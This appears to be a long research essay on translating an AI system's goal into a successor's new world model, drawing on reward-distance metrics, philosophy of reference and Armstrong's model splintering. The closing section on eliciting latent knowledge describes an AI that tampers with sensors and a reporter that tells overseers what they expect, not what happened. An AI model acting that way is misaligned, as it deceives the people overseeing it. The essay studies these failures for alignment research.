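De Blanc's map turned the goal of standing in the second place into roughly (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). One possible successor accepts either the second or the third place, so its goal is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Another wants only the second place, so its goal is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when rewards depend only on the state reached, canonicalisation merely shifts them by a constant. The Pearson step alone therefore gives the EPIC distance.

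If all five places have equal weight, the translated goal has a correlation of 0.919 with the first successor's goal and 0.875 with the second's. The distances are √(0.081/2) = 0.20 and √(0.125/2) = 0.25. A company that measured only these distances would judge the two successors almost equally faithful. But the correlation between the successors' own goals is just 0.612, which puts them 0.44 apart, close to the maximum of 0.45 for two goals at distances of 0.20 and 0.25 from a third. This happens because the translated goal gives the third place 0.5, halfway between the values in the two successors' goals.

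Watching the successors might not reveal the difference, because neither can stand still and moving back and forth between the second and third places is an optimal plan for both. If they gained the ability to stand still, the first successor might stay in the third place, which has no value to the second successor.

Equal weighting was also a choice, and other choices give different answers:

| Weight on each place | Translated goal to "second or third" | Translated goal to "second only" | Between the successors |
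|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 40% each on the second and third, the rest shared equally | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 1% on the third, the rest shared equally | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

An agent with the translated goal would spend most of its time in the second and third places. Weighting the places roughly by that time reverses the order, so the successor that wants only the second place becomes the closer match. If the third place is rare, all three goals look alike, and if it has no weight, the distances between them are zero.

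Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage whose measured distance from the true reward depends heavily on which moves are used to measure it. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The distance was 0.017 over the moves of an agent acting at random. Over an expert's moves it was 0.00005, no more than the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Over a mixture of random and expert moves, which sometimes reached the spot, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30, about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

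The researchers recommend covering a broad range of plausible moves. For a successor, those have to include any it could bring about. The predecessor's records would be a poor sample because they contain few visits to places that only the successor has a reason to seek.

### When the two systems have no states in common

EPIC, DARD and STARC, which date from 2020 to 2023, all assume a single list of states and actions, which two systems with different ontologies don't have. A 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still presents them as the main distances for evaluating reward models. Some newer work keeps the assumption, including *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025), which deals with missing data. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that can step only to neighbouring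 squares will make fewer than 400. The paper's distance adds further averages to the canonical form so that the missing moves distort it less. In the paper's tests, it was better than earlier distances at showing that rewards inferred from the same agent were similar.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does not use a shared list. It measures distances between the states of different models and proves a triangle inequality across three of them. In a series of successor systems, the distance from the first to the last is therefore at most the sum of the distances from each system to the next. Like other bisimulation metrics, the metric needs a reward in every model.

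*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, describes a way to compare systems whose observations belong to different spaces. No direct distance between a state of one and a state of the other makes sense in that case. The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* compares relations instead. It looks for a pairing in which two states that are far apart in one model correspond to two states that are equally far apart in the other:

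GW = inf_π ∬ |*D*₁(*x*, *x*′) − *D*₂(*y*, *y*′)| dπ(*x*, *y*) dπ(*x*′, *y*′).

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are distances within each model, and the formula takes the lowest value over all pairings π, which may be probabilistic. *TERRA* (2026) applies this to state-action pairs, and counts two of them as close if they have similar results and rewards. It proves that, under certain conditions, GW is at most twice the error of the best possible map between the models. If GW is 0.3, no map that meets the conditions can have an error below 0.15. Engineers could use such a bound to rule out a good translation before searching for one.

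A low value shows much less. Suppose one agent wants to reach the left end of a corridor and another wants to reach the right end of an identical corridor. If we flip one corridor and swap its left and right steps, every internal distance matches, so GW is zero. But if both agents are in the same corridor, they walk in opposite directions. The survey mentions a variant that starts from a few known matches. Knowing which wall is the left one in both models would rule out the mirror image.

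### The same goal built from different features

Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe goals in terms of features of a whole course of events, or *trajectory*, written ξ. In their formalism an ontology is a function λ that gives each trajectory a list of feature strengths, λ(ξ). A second list, *R*, records how much the agent likes each feature. The *return*, or total value, of a trajectory is

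*G*(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), *R*⟩,

which means multiplying each strength by its reward and adding up the results.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice judges stories by rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, with rewards of −2, 2, 1 and −1. She gives a story with one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons −3. Another child, Ben, might use only two features: "surprise", which is twice the non-linearity plus the scariness, and "conduct", which is twice the rule-breaking plus the moral lessons. If he gives surprise a reward of 1 and conduct a reward of −1, he agrees with Alice about this story and every other one. Comparing their reward lists entry by entry wouldn't reveal this, because the lists have different lengths. Lang and Forré point out that any return function can also be written trivially with a single feature, "goodness", whose strength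 is the return. We therefore can't tell from identical returns whether two agents share concepts.

A *linear ontology translation* is a fixed table of weights, Ψ, that converts one agent's feature strengths into the other's for every trajectory. From Alice's features to Ben's it is

Ψ = [ 0 2 1 0 ; 2 0 0 1 ],

with one row for surprise and one for conduct. The goal travels in the opposite direction, as it does with de Blanc's φ. Swapping the rows and columns of Ψ and applying the result to Ben's rewards, (1, −1), gives (−2, 2, 1, −1), which are Alice's.

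One model *covers* another if it can express every return function the other can, along with the matching feedback from an evaluator. Theorem 3.5 in the paper shows that this holds if a linear ontology translation converts the first model's features into the second's and also converts the evaluator's beliefs correctly. If the second model allows every possible assignment of rewards to features, then covering it also requires such a translation. The condition on beliefs matters because people can misjudge features. For example, someone reviewing code may miss a security flaw and so believe that its strength is 0 when it is 1. Alice's features can express any goal that Ben could have, but Ben's can't express a liking for scariness alone, because no table of weights recovers scariness from surprise and conduct.

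Lang and Forré wrote about people who evaluate AI systems, but the algebra also applies to a predecessor in Ben's position and a successor in Alice's. The beliefs aren't needed if someone already knows the predecessor's rewards and doesn't have to infer them from feedback. If a translation Ψ exists, the successor's features can express the predecessor's goal exactly, but whether the successor has that goal depends on its own rewards.

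One way to measure how far two goals differ is to correlate the two systems' returns over many trajectories, without comparing features. Gleave and colleagues tested this method as a baseline for EPIC. When agents start from varying states, reward shaping can move the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and in one test the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56. The method also needs trajectories that both systems can evaluate. Lang and Forré's formalism likewise requires both ontologies to take the same sequences of states and actions as input, but two systems with separate world models may share only their raw observations.

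## Cases the old concepts did not distinguish

A successor may distinguish cases that its predecessor treated as the same, or may not use one of the predecessor's categories, even when the two systems share all their observations. The old goal then doesn't clearly determine how to evaluate some of the outcomes the successor can bring about. The distance between the two goals is undefined for those outcomes until someone decides how the old goal applies to them.

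### What can happen to a category

A new ontology can split an old category. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam gives the example of jade, which is two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, yet both have the same texture. A system built to collect as much jade as possible can keep doing so after learning this, because every piece of either mineral is still a piece of jade. But it can now give up some of one mineral to get more of the other, and nobody has specified whether a kilogram of nephrite is worth as much as a kilogram of jadeite. A map like de Blanc's φ would value them equally by default.

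New concepts can also merge two old categories. Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, discuss the names Hesperus, for a bright body seen in the evening, and Phosphorus, for one seen in the morning. Both turned out to be the planet Venus. Suppose a telescope's controller gets +1 for each picture of Hesperus and −1 for each picture of Phosphorus. Once the controller represents both as Venus, a picture of Venus has two values. If the controller averages them, it gets zero and will ignore the planet. Restating the goal in terms of the time of day would preserve the old behaviour, but perhaps not the goal's purpose.

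Sometimes the new categories only partly overlap the old ones. Putnam notes that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common hidden cause, while others are only clusters of symptoms. A health service might aim to reduce the number of people with a chronic wasting cough, and its successor might classify patients by whether they carry the tuberculosis bacterium. Replacing "has the cough" with "has the bacterium" in the goal would leave out patients whose cough comes from lung cancer and add carriers who feel well.

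Finally, a category may disappear. Chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston escaped from burning things, but the term appears to refer to nothing real (Rivat, 2025, *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*). A controller built to keep phlogiston out of a workshop's air has no goal left unless somebody works out the goal's purpose. If the purpose was to keep the air breathable, a goal about oxygen can replace the old one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor and finds a new justification for doing so. A goal of pleasing God would be harder for her to keep, because she no longer believes in God.

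### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference website started by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, works through a split in detail. Its example is a *diamond maximiser*, an AI whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to define, since it doesn't seem to involve complicated human values and the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

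The programmers in the story know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI's world model represents each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the AI learns from experiments that atoms have parts, and it adopts a nuclear model that contains no type-6 objects for the old function to count.

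A person in this position would say that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, and that a bond had turned out to be a sharing of electrons. *Utility rebinding* means attaching the terms of an old utility function to the parts of a new world model in this way. People do this almost without noticing, but Arbital calls it an open problem. De Blanc's φ is a candidate formula for models with a short list of states, so Arbital goes a little too far in saying that there is no candidate at all. But φ cannot use the fact that objects have parts and bonds.

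An AI could face this problem long before it discovered any new physics. A practical system would represent an aeroplane's wing as a wing when working on aerodynamics, and as atoms only when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, an AI is therefore likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds well before it learns anything new about what they are made of.

Suppose the rebinding to "nucleus with six protons" succeeds. The AI's model of physics now includes neutrons too. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond depends on whether "carbon" means any nucleus with six protons or only a stable one. The programmers had never heard of neutrons, so they did not intend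 one definition rather than the other.

Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and then they learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees also have. A chimpanzee's brain has a similar architecture to a person's but a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees feel empathy and can work out how to reach their goals, but they lack recursive language. People might agree on these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. Anyone who redefines "person" as a particular set of brain regions and abilities answers that question by choosing the definition, perhaps without noticing.

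The argument that rebinding settles a question of value starts from two rebindings that agree about every ordinary diamond but disagree about carbon-14. Even if the AI knows everything about carbon-14, including its mass, bonds and rate of decay, none of these facts favours one rebinding over the other. So whoever picks one is assigning carbon-14 a value that nobody had assigned it before. Leaving carbon-14 with the value of "carbon" is one of the two options, so it is also a choice.

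One could reply that whether carbon-14 counts depends on why the programmers wanted diamond. It would work for drill bits but not for something meant to last forever. I think this reply is right about many everyday goals, whose purpose someone can look up or ask about.

 But a fact about purposes helps only because a purpose contains further values, and the programmers gave the diamond maximiser none beyond diamond itself.

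Arbital suggests separating out the formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind "carbon" if carbon had only one isotope, or how to recognise borderline cases and refer them to someone. The AI could refer those cases to its programmers, but its concept of a programmer would also have to survive the change.

### Two successors that both seem faithful

Suppose either of two successors could replace the AI that uses the atomic model. One counts every nucleus with six protons as carbon, and the other counts only the stable ones. Mined diamonds contain almost no carbon-14, so both successors agree with the predecessor about them. EPIC or STARC, applied only to mined diamonds, would give both successors a distance of practically zero from the old goal.

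The two successors have reason to act differently once they can make carbon-14, which neutrons produce from nitrogen. The first can then add to its total by turning nitrogen from the air into carbon-14 diamond, but doing so adds nothing to the second's total.

The predecessor's goal doesn't show which successor is faithful. The predecessor would have counted a crystal of carbon-14 as diamond, because it would have found atoms that bond like carbon. But it would also have counted a good enough fake, which wouldn't show that its goal included fakes. The dispute is over whether counting carbon-14 would have been a correct application of the old goal or a mistake that better instruments could expose.

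### Whatever the word really referred to

Philosophers of language have studied the same kind of dispute. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes contain a compound he calls XYZ instead of H2O. The two liquids taste the same and quench thirst equally well, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told them apart. An English speaker from Earth who was shown some XYZ might have called it "water". On Putnam's view that would have been a mistake, because "water" already meant whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in Earth's lakes, even though chemists didn't yet know what that was.

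Kripke similarly argues in *Naming and Necessity* that a description can fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning, and that "heat is the motion of molecules" is a necessary truth even though people had to discover it.

This suggests that the predecessor's goal concerns whatever its terms referred to, and that a better ontology describes that thing more accurately. If the goal was to store water, a tank of XYZ never met it. But Putnam's speakers on the two planets can be exact duplicates and still mean different things by "water". Oddly, then, two AI systems with identical internals, one built on each planet, would have different goals, and no inspection of their utility functions would reveal the difference.

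For carbon-14, the rule seems to favour the successor that counts protons, since chemists classify atoms that way. But Putnam counts liquids as the same if they share important properties, and he says that importance depends on people's interests. Composition usually matters most, but someone who is using XYZ as water may call it water, and whether a tiger-like animal from Mars with silicon chemistry is a tiger depends on the context. A chemist has good reason to care more about bonds than about stability, while someone who wants a diamond to last has good reason to care more about stability. One would therefore need to know which properties matter for the goal before one could tell what "carbon" referred to in it.

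The rule also doesn't help with jade, a word that covers two minerals. Putnam adds that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, but knowing that a word covers two kinds doesn't settle how to weigh them. *Externalism without Essentialism* rejects Kripke's view that natural kinds have essences, on the grounds that it doesn't fit how scientists classify things. It argues that without essences, Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth loses its support.

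Some terms may never have had a single referent. Hartry Field argued for this in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), a narrower claim than the general indeterminacy that Quine and Putnam defended. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, "mass" in the mouths of Newtonians partially refers to two quantities in Einstein's physics. An object's *proper mass*, *m*₀, is the same at every speed. Its *relativistic mass* grows with its speed *v*:

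*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Newton's mass was constant, and multiplying it by velocity gave momentum. Proper mass is constant but doesn't give momentum in that way, and relativistic mass gives momentum but isn't constant.

A Newtonian predecessor might aim to maximize the total mass of the particles circling a ring. A successor that counts proper mass will add particles, while one that counts relativistic mass can also speed up the particles already there. At 300 metres per second, the two totals differ by about one part in two trillion, so one could hardly use the predecessor's records to distinguish between the successors. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic total is 25% higher.

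Physicists now seem to have dropped relativistic mass in favour of rest mass (also called proper mass), as Vargas (2022) observes in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*. That choice came long after Newton and doesn't show that he meant rest mass all along.

Cases like this may be unusual. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that this doesn't normally leave it open what the terms refer to. His argument is less reassuring for goals than for science, because a capable successor has a reason to seek out abnormal cases whenever they, like the fast particles, offer an easy way to increase its total.

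If a category has been dropped, the rule gives a goal that refers to nothing. We could avoid this by letting "phlogiston" refer to whatever causes the events that chemists used it to explain. Rivat objects that this makes reference too easy, since almost every term would then refer to something. There may also be several things a term could refer to, at different scales. Galileo's "heaviness" could refer to a property of objects near the ground, to a force between those objects and the Earth, to the curvature of space-time, or to collections of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The choice matters if a machine's goal is to make a crate less heavy. If heaviness is a property of the crate, the machine has to change the crate, but if it is a force between the crate and the Earth, taking the crate far into space will also work.

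Rivat's solution is to accept a referent only if one can specify it within the range of conditions where the theory predicts accurately. A similar limit would suit goals. People could treat the predecessor's goal as settled where its world model was accurate and as open elsewhere.

### Problems of unequal difficulty

Pärnpuu argues that writers on the subject have treated several problems as one. The easiest can be solved with a *bridge law*, which links a term in one theory to a term in another, as physicists link heat to the motion of molecules. Problems are harder when many lower-level states can produce the same higher-level one. Pain, for example, may involve different brain activity in different people, and an agent that moved to a purely physical model would still have to recognise all of it as pain. Pärnpuu puts the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's in the hardest group. Following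 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu holds that the old concepts have no logical relation to the new ones, so more data would not be enough and the agent would have to understand the theories themselves.

Changes of context are a separate group. An AI that drives people to work in order to raise economic output might learn astrophysics and conclude that its work has no noticeable effect on the scale of the universe. Its concept of output would not have changed.

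This division lets engineers work on the easier cases without waiting for a general theory. But it ranks cases by how hard it is to relate the two theories, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to carry over a goal. Carbon has a simple bridge law, but how to value carbon-14 is still an open question. Mass is in the hardest group, yet at everyday speeds it makes no practical difference which quantity a successor counts.

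### Rules for the open cases

A successor still has to handle cases that neither the facts nor the old words decide. Treating each new case like the old cases it most resembles isn't enough. Stuart Armstrong's work on *model splintering*, in which a better model makes a previously clear concept ambiguous, helps explain why.

*Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A refined model may have extra features, and a map takes its environments to the old ones. Armstrong calls a new reward a *refactoring* of the old one if, like *U*∘φ, it gives each new environment that corresponds to an old one the same reward as that old environment.

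One example is a store that contains only smooth red cubes and furry blue eggs. The old model records only colour, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model also records shape and texture. Counting cubes, counting smooth objects, and any weighted mixture of these counts whose weights add up to 1 are all refactorings of the old reward, and they all give the same value for any objects in the store. But a new furry red cube would add 1 to a count of red objects, 0 to a count of smooth ones, and 0.5 to an equal mixture of the two. It resembles the old red objects in colour and shape and the blue ones in texture, and the old reward does not determine how much weight each resemblance should get.

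Armstrong excludes contrived refactorings, such as "count every red object except that one". A reward splinters only when natural refactorings disagree with each other. Extra detail does not always splinter a reward. If some of the red cubes turn out to be reddish purple but are still smooth cubes, the natural refactorings still agree.

A series of small steps can hide a splintering. Suppose a first successor still records only colour but works in a larger store, where colour and shape vary independently. Counting red objects carries over naturally. A second successor adds shape to its model, and counting red objects carries over again. But if we go straight from the original store to the second successor, counting cubes is just as natural. The intermediate step favoured counting red objects only because the first successor had no concept of shape. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look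 for splintering by comparing its latest model directly with the original training conditions. For a series of AI systems, that means checking the tenth against the first as well as the ninth.

A more careful rule keeps every admissible extension of the old goal and gives a verdict only where they all agree. Let *w* be the value of a carbon-14 atom in a diamond, where an ordinary carbon atom is worth 1, and suppose that any *w* from 0 to 1 is admissible. A successor could follow one of three plans:

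| Plan | Ordinary diamond | Carbon-14 diamond | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 90 + 5*w* |
| C | 0 | 150 | 150*w* |

Plan A is better than B for every admissible *w*, so a successor that chose B over A would be departing from the old goal. Plan C is better than A only if *w* is above two-thirds, so the old goal does not determine whether a successor that chose C would be departing from it. This rule seems the fairest for comparing goals, since it counts real disagreements and leaves the rest open. But an agent with a choice between A and C still has to pick one, and someone has to decide which extensions are admissible. If *w* could be as high as 3, the old goal would not determine the choice between A and B either.

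Armstrong recommends that an AI that has to act become more conservative as its reward splinters, or ask for guidance at those points. A strictly conservative AI would rank each plan by the lowest value that any admissible extension gives it. The extensions agree about ordinary diamond, which puts their values on a common scale. Plan A then scores 100, B scores 90 and C scores 0, so the AI chooses A.

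Caution is not neutral here, because the AI ranks the plans exactly as it would if carbon-14 were worthless. The same rule can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a plan would benefit people by 10 units and harm chimpanzees by 15, and a chimpanzee's interests might count for anything from nothing to as much as a person's. The plan's lowest possible value is −5, so the AI rejects it, just as it would if chimpanzees counted fully. The rule counts borderline cases when they would be harmed but ignores them when they would add value. Many people would be happy with that policy, but it is still a view about value.

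Caution also doesn't help if the AI fails to notice that its goal has become ambiguous. Pärnpuu reproduces a table in which Armstrong rates the dangers of different ontological crises. Armstrong rates a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the utility function as the most dangerous, because people would find it hard to detect. He gives a low rating to a crisis that scrambles the function so completely that the AI can no longer influence it.

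Armstrong's larger aim is *value extrapolation*, extending a goal to new cases much as people extend their own moral ideas. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing, but now looks like a loose collection that includes reputation, integrity, chastity and vengeance. "Happiness" may also turn out to be a loose collection. Happy people today usually have friends, good health and a continuous stream of experience, and it is unclear whether a being without continuous experience could be happy. Armstrong thinks such questions have no answer waiting to be discovered, although some answers are plainly bad, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy. This approach requires a reasonable way to extend the goal to the cases that come up, not a theory that covers every possible world. Two successors could each extend the goal reasonably and still disagree, and anyone who ranked one above the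 other would be adding to the predecessor's goal.

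## Why several translations can fit the same evidence

Imagine a predecessor whose world model contains two rooms, A and B, which look exactly alike. The predecessor can either "switch", which moves it to the other room, or "stay", which leaves it where it is. Its successor has learned a model of the same building from scratch and calls the rooms X and Y. The predecessor's goal is to be in room A, and someone has to restate that goal for the successor.

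Matching A with X and B with Y preserves everything in the two models. Switching from A leads to B, just as switching from X leads to Y, and the sensors give the same signal in every room. Matching A with Y and B with X preserves just as much. Over X and Y, the translated goal is (1, 0) under one map and (0, 1) under the other. The EPIC distance between these goals is 1, the largest possible.

Both maps get a perfect score on de Blanc's measure, so his search could end at either, depending on where it started. His requirements also conflict here. He wants a map that doesn't depend on the names of the states. Swapping X and Y leaves the successor's model unchanged, so such a map must treat X and Y alike, and for the same reason it must treat A and B alike. The only map that does this divides each new room evenly between the old ones, which makes both rooms worth 0.5 and gives the successor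 no reason to prefer either. But de Blanc also requires a map between identical models to match each state to a single counterpart, and an even split doesn't do that. The corridor example didn't have this problem because its sensors distinguished the left end from the right.

If we knew that both models described the same robot at noon, and that one placed it in A and the other in X, only one map would remain. Comparing the models' structures can't reveal this fact, because neither structure contains it.

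### Translation manuals and permuted words

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that something similar is true of language in general. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" also fit. Whenever one of these is present the others are too, so pointing doesn't help. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

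The disagreement matters when someone acts on a translation. Suppose a predecessor's goal is to have as many gavagai as possible. If a gavagai is a rabbit, ten rabbits that live for one day are better than one rabbit that lives for fourteen. If a gavagai is a day-long stage of a rabbit, the single rabbit is better, by fourteen to ten. Under a manual that also adjusted the words for counting, the ten rabbits would be better again. Translating one term at a time is dangerous because a successor could take "gavagai" from one manual and "how many" from another.

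Whole theories can differ in the same way. Quine's *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975) discusses an example from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and objects keep their size as they move. In the other, space is finite and everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre, including the rulers, so no measurement can distinguish the theories. A predecessor with the first theory and the goal of making a metal rod as long as possible would have no reason to move the rod. A successor with the second theory, which matched "length" with "length", would carry the rod towards wherever its model placed the centre. Matching "length" with "length compared to a nearby ruler" would prevent this. The two models predict the same observations, so testing their predictions wouldn't expose the bad match.

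Hilary Putnam gave the most general version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose a small world has a diamond, a coin and an egg, and "is in the vault" applies to the diamond and the coin. We can reinterpret the words so that "the diamond" refers to the coin, "the coin" to the egg and "the egg" to the diamond, while "is in the vault" applies to the coin and the egg. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true, because the predicate now covers the coin, and "the egg is in the vault" is still false. More generally, if π is any rearrangement of the objects, a name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate that covered the set *E* now covers π(*E*). Since *a* is in *E* exactly when π(*a*) is in π(*E*), every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones. In his own example, Putnam reinterprets "a cat is on a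 mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, and the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

This argument works for any world, not just one with two rooms that look alike, because it changes what the predicates apply to along with the names. An engineer who accepted any map that made a list of the predecessor's statements true would have no way to rule out the alternative translations. De Blanc's method can rule out some of them because it keeps the sensors and actions the same, which fixes part of the interpretation.

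An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that one can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the reply requires words to actually stand in the causal relation to what they refer to, which is stronger than requiring the sentence "words refer to their causes" to come out true. Lewis's point has a practical application to machines, because engineers can trace the wire from a camera to a network's input without relying on the network's description of its inputs.

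### Charity and hidden disagreement

An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes can explain the same remark by different combinations of meaning and belief. Donald Davidson's solution, in papers such as *Radical Interpretation* (1973), was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there. He gave the example of a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the companion's eyesight is good and the boat is close, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to be mistaken about the mast.

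Charity is a sensible way to begin translating, but a poor way to find out whether two goals differ. In the two-room building, suppose an interpreter chooses the map that makes the successor's goal agree best with the predecessor's. If the successor wants to be in X, the interpreter matches A with X. If it wants to be in Y, the interpreter matches A with Y. The distance that the interpreter reports is

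min_φ *D*(*U*∘φ, *V*),

where *U* is the predecessor's utility function, *V* is the successor's and *D* is a distance such as EPIC. For every successor that prefers one room to the other, this minimum is zero. The interpreter would certify all of them as faithful, including one that spends its time in the wrong room. A building whose rooms all look different leaves fewer maps to choose from, and so less room to hide a disagreement, but an interpreter who maximises agreement will use whatever freedom is left.

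Davidson recommended that interpreters favor agreement but allow for errors they can explain. He thought that two people need a background of agreement before they can disagree about anything. Under Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity*, also from 1973, the interpreter goes further and attributes the beliefs that a person in the speaker's position would be likely to have, including mistaken ones. When comparing goals, it is safer to choose the map using only evidence about predictions, sensors and actions, and to look at the successor's goal afterwards. This is a reason not to fit the map to both systems' rewards at once, even though a map that takes account of reward can preserve plans better.

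### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis thought that the correct interpretation depends partly on what the world is like. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. Being an electron is a very natural property, unlike being either an electron or a Tuesday. He measured a property's naturalness roughly by how briefly it can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. More natural properties are more *eligible* to be what a word means, so the best interpretation balances eligibility against fit with how people use their words. On this view, "cat" means cats because the cherry interpretation, though it fits, assigns the word a much less natural property.

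This handles the most contrived permutations well, but it leaves three difficulties for anyone translating goals. The first is that the length of a definition depends on the starting vocabulary. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" is the reverse. In a language whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention the date. Lewis would answer that naturalness belongs to the properties and not to anyone's vocabulary, but a company comparing two systems with different vocabularies has no way to measure naturalness directly.

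Many goals also concern things that aren't especially natural. Aisles, clean kitchens and jade all have untidy definitions in physics, and a strong preference for natural properties would pull a goal about jade towards one of the two minerals. Lewis's balance is supposed to prevent this, but he gave no rate at which a gain in eligibility makes up for a loss of fit. Finally, eligibility can't help with the two rooms, since being in A is exactly as natural as being in B. (Later work on *natural latents* tries to answer Quine with mathematical conditions under which two models must share a concept.)

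Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks have run into the same trade-off. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations one allows. They describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for example whether the objects matched within each pair. No grouping of its neurons matched the steps of the expected algorithm, but a match appeared after a simple rotation of the network's internal coordinates.

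If there is no limit on the translations allowed, finding one that fits shows nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions a map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. They also learned such maps in practice, including for the task of completing sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The algorithm for this task first checks the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The proof relies on what they call extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, so testing on new inputs rules out some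 bad maps. They found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for a better match, which is the same problem as Lewis's missing exchange rate.

### Asking a model what it knows

Christiano and colleagues turned the choice between translations into an engineering problem. In their example, an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a building full of locks, sensors and other machinery. It contains a *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the SmartVault carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. This goes wrong if some complicated sequence of actions swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.

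A predictor that correctly foresees the false picture presumably has some internal record of the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the AI to report such facts. The proposed tool is a *reporter*, a component trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" by reading the predictor's internal state. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer correctly in situations they can't judge. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

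The predictor and the human each have a model made of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. People want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's conclusions about what is happening into the human's variables and reads the answer from them. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a human who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

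| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | Yes |

The training data can contain only situations like those in the top two rows, where people can see what happened, so both reporters get every training question right. If the people make a few mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them. Training on human answers is a form of charity, because it rewards any reading of the predictor that makes the human right. Putnam's argument suggests there may be other such readings besides these two. For instance, a reporter might consistently use a scrambled dictionary that happens to make the trainers' answers true.

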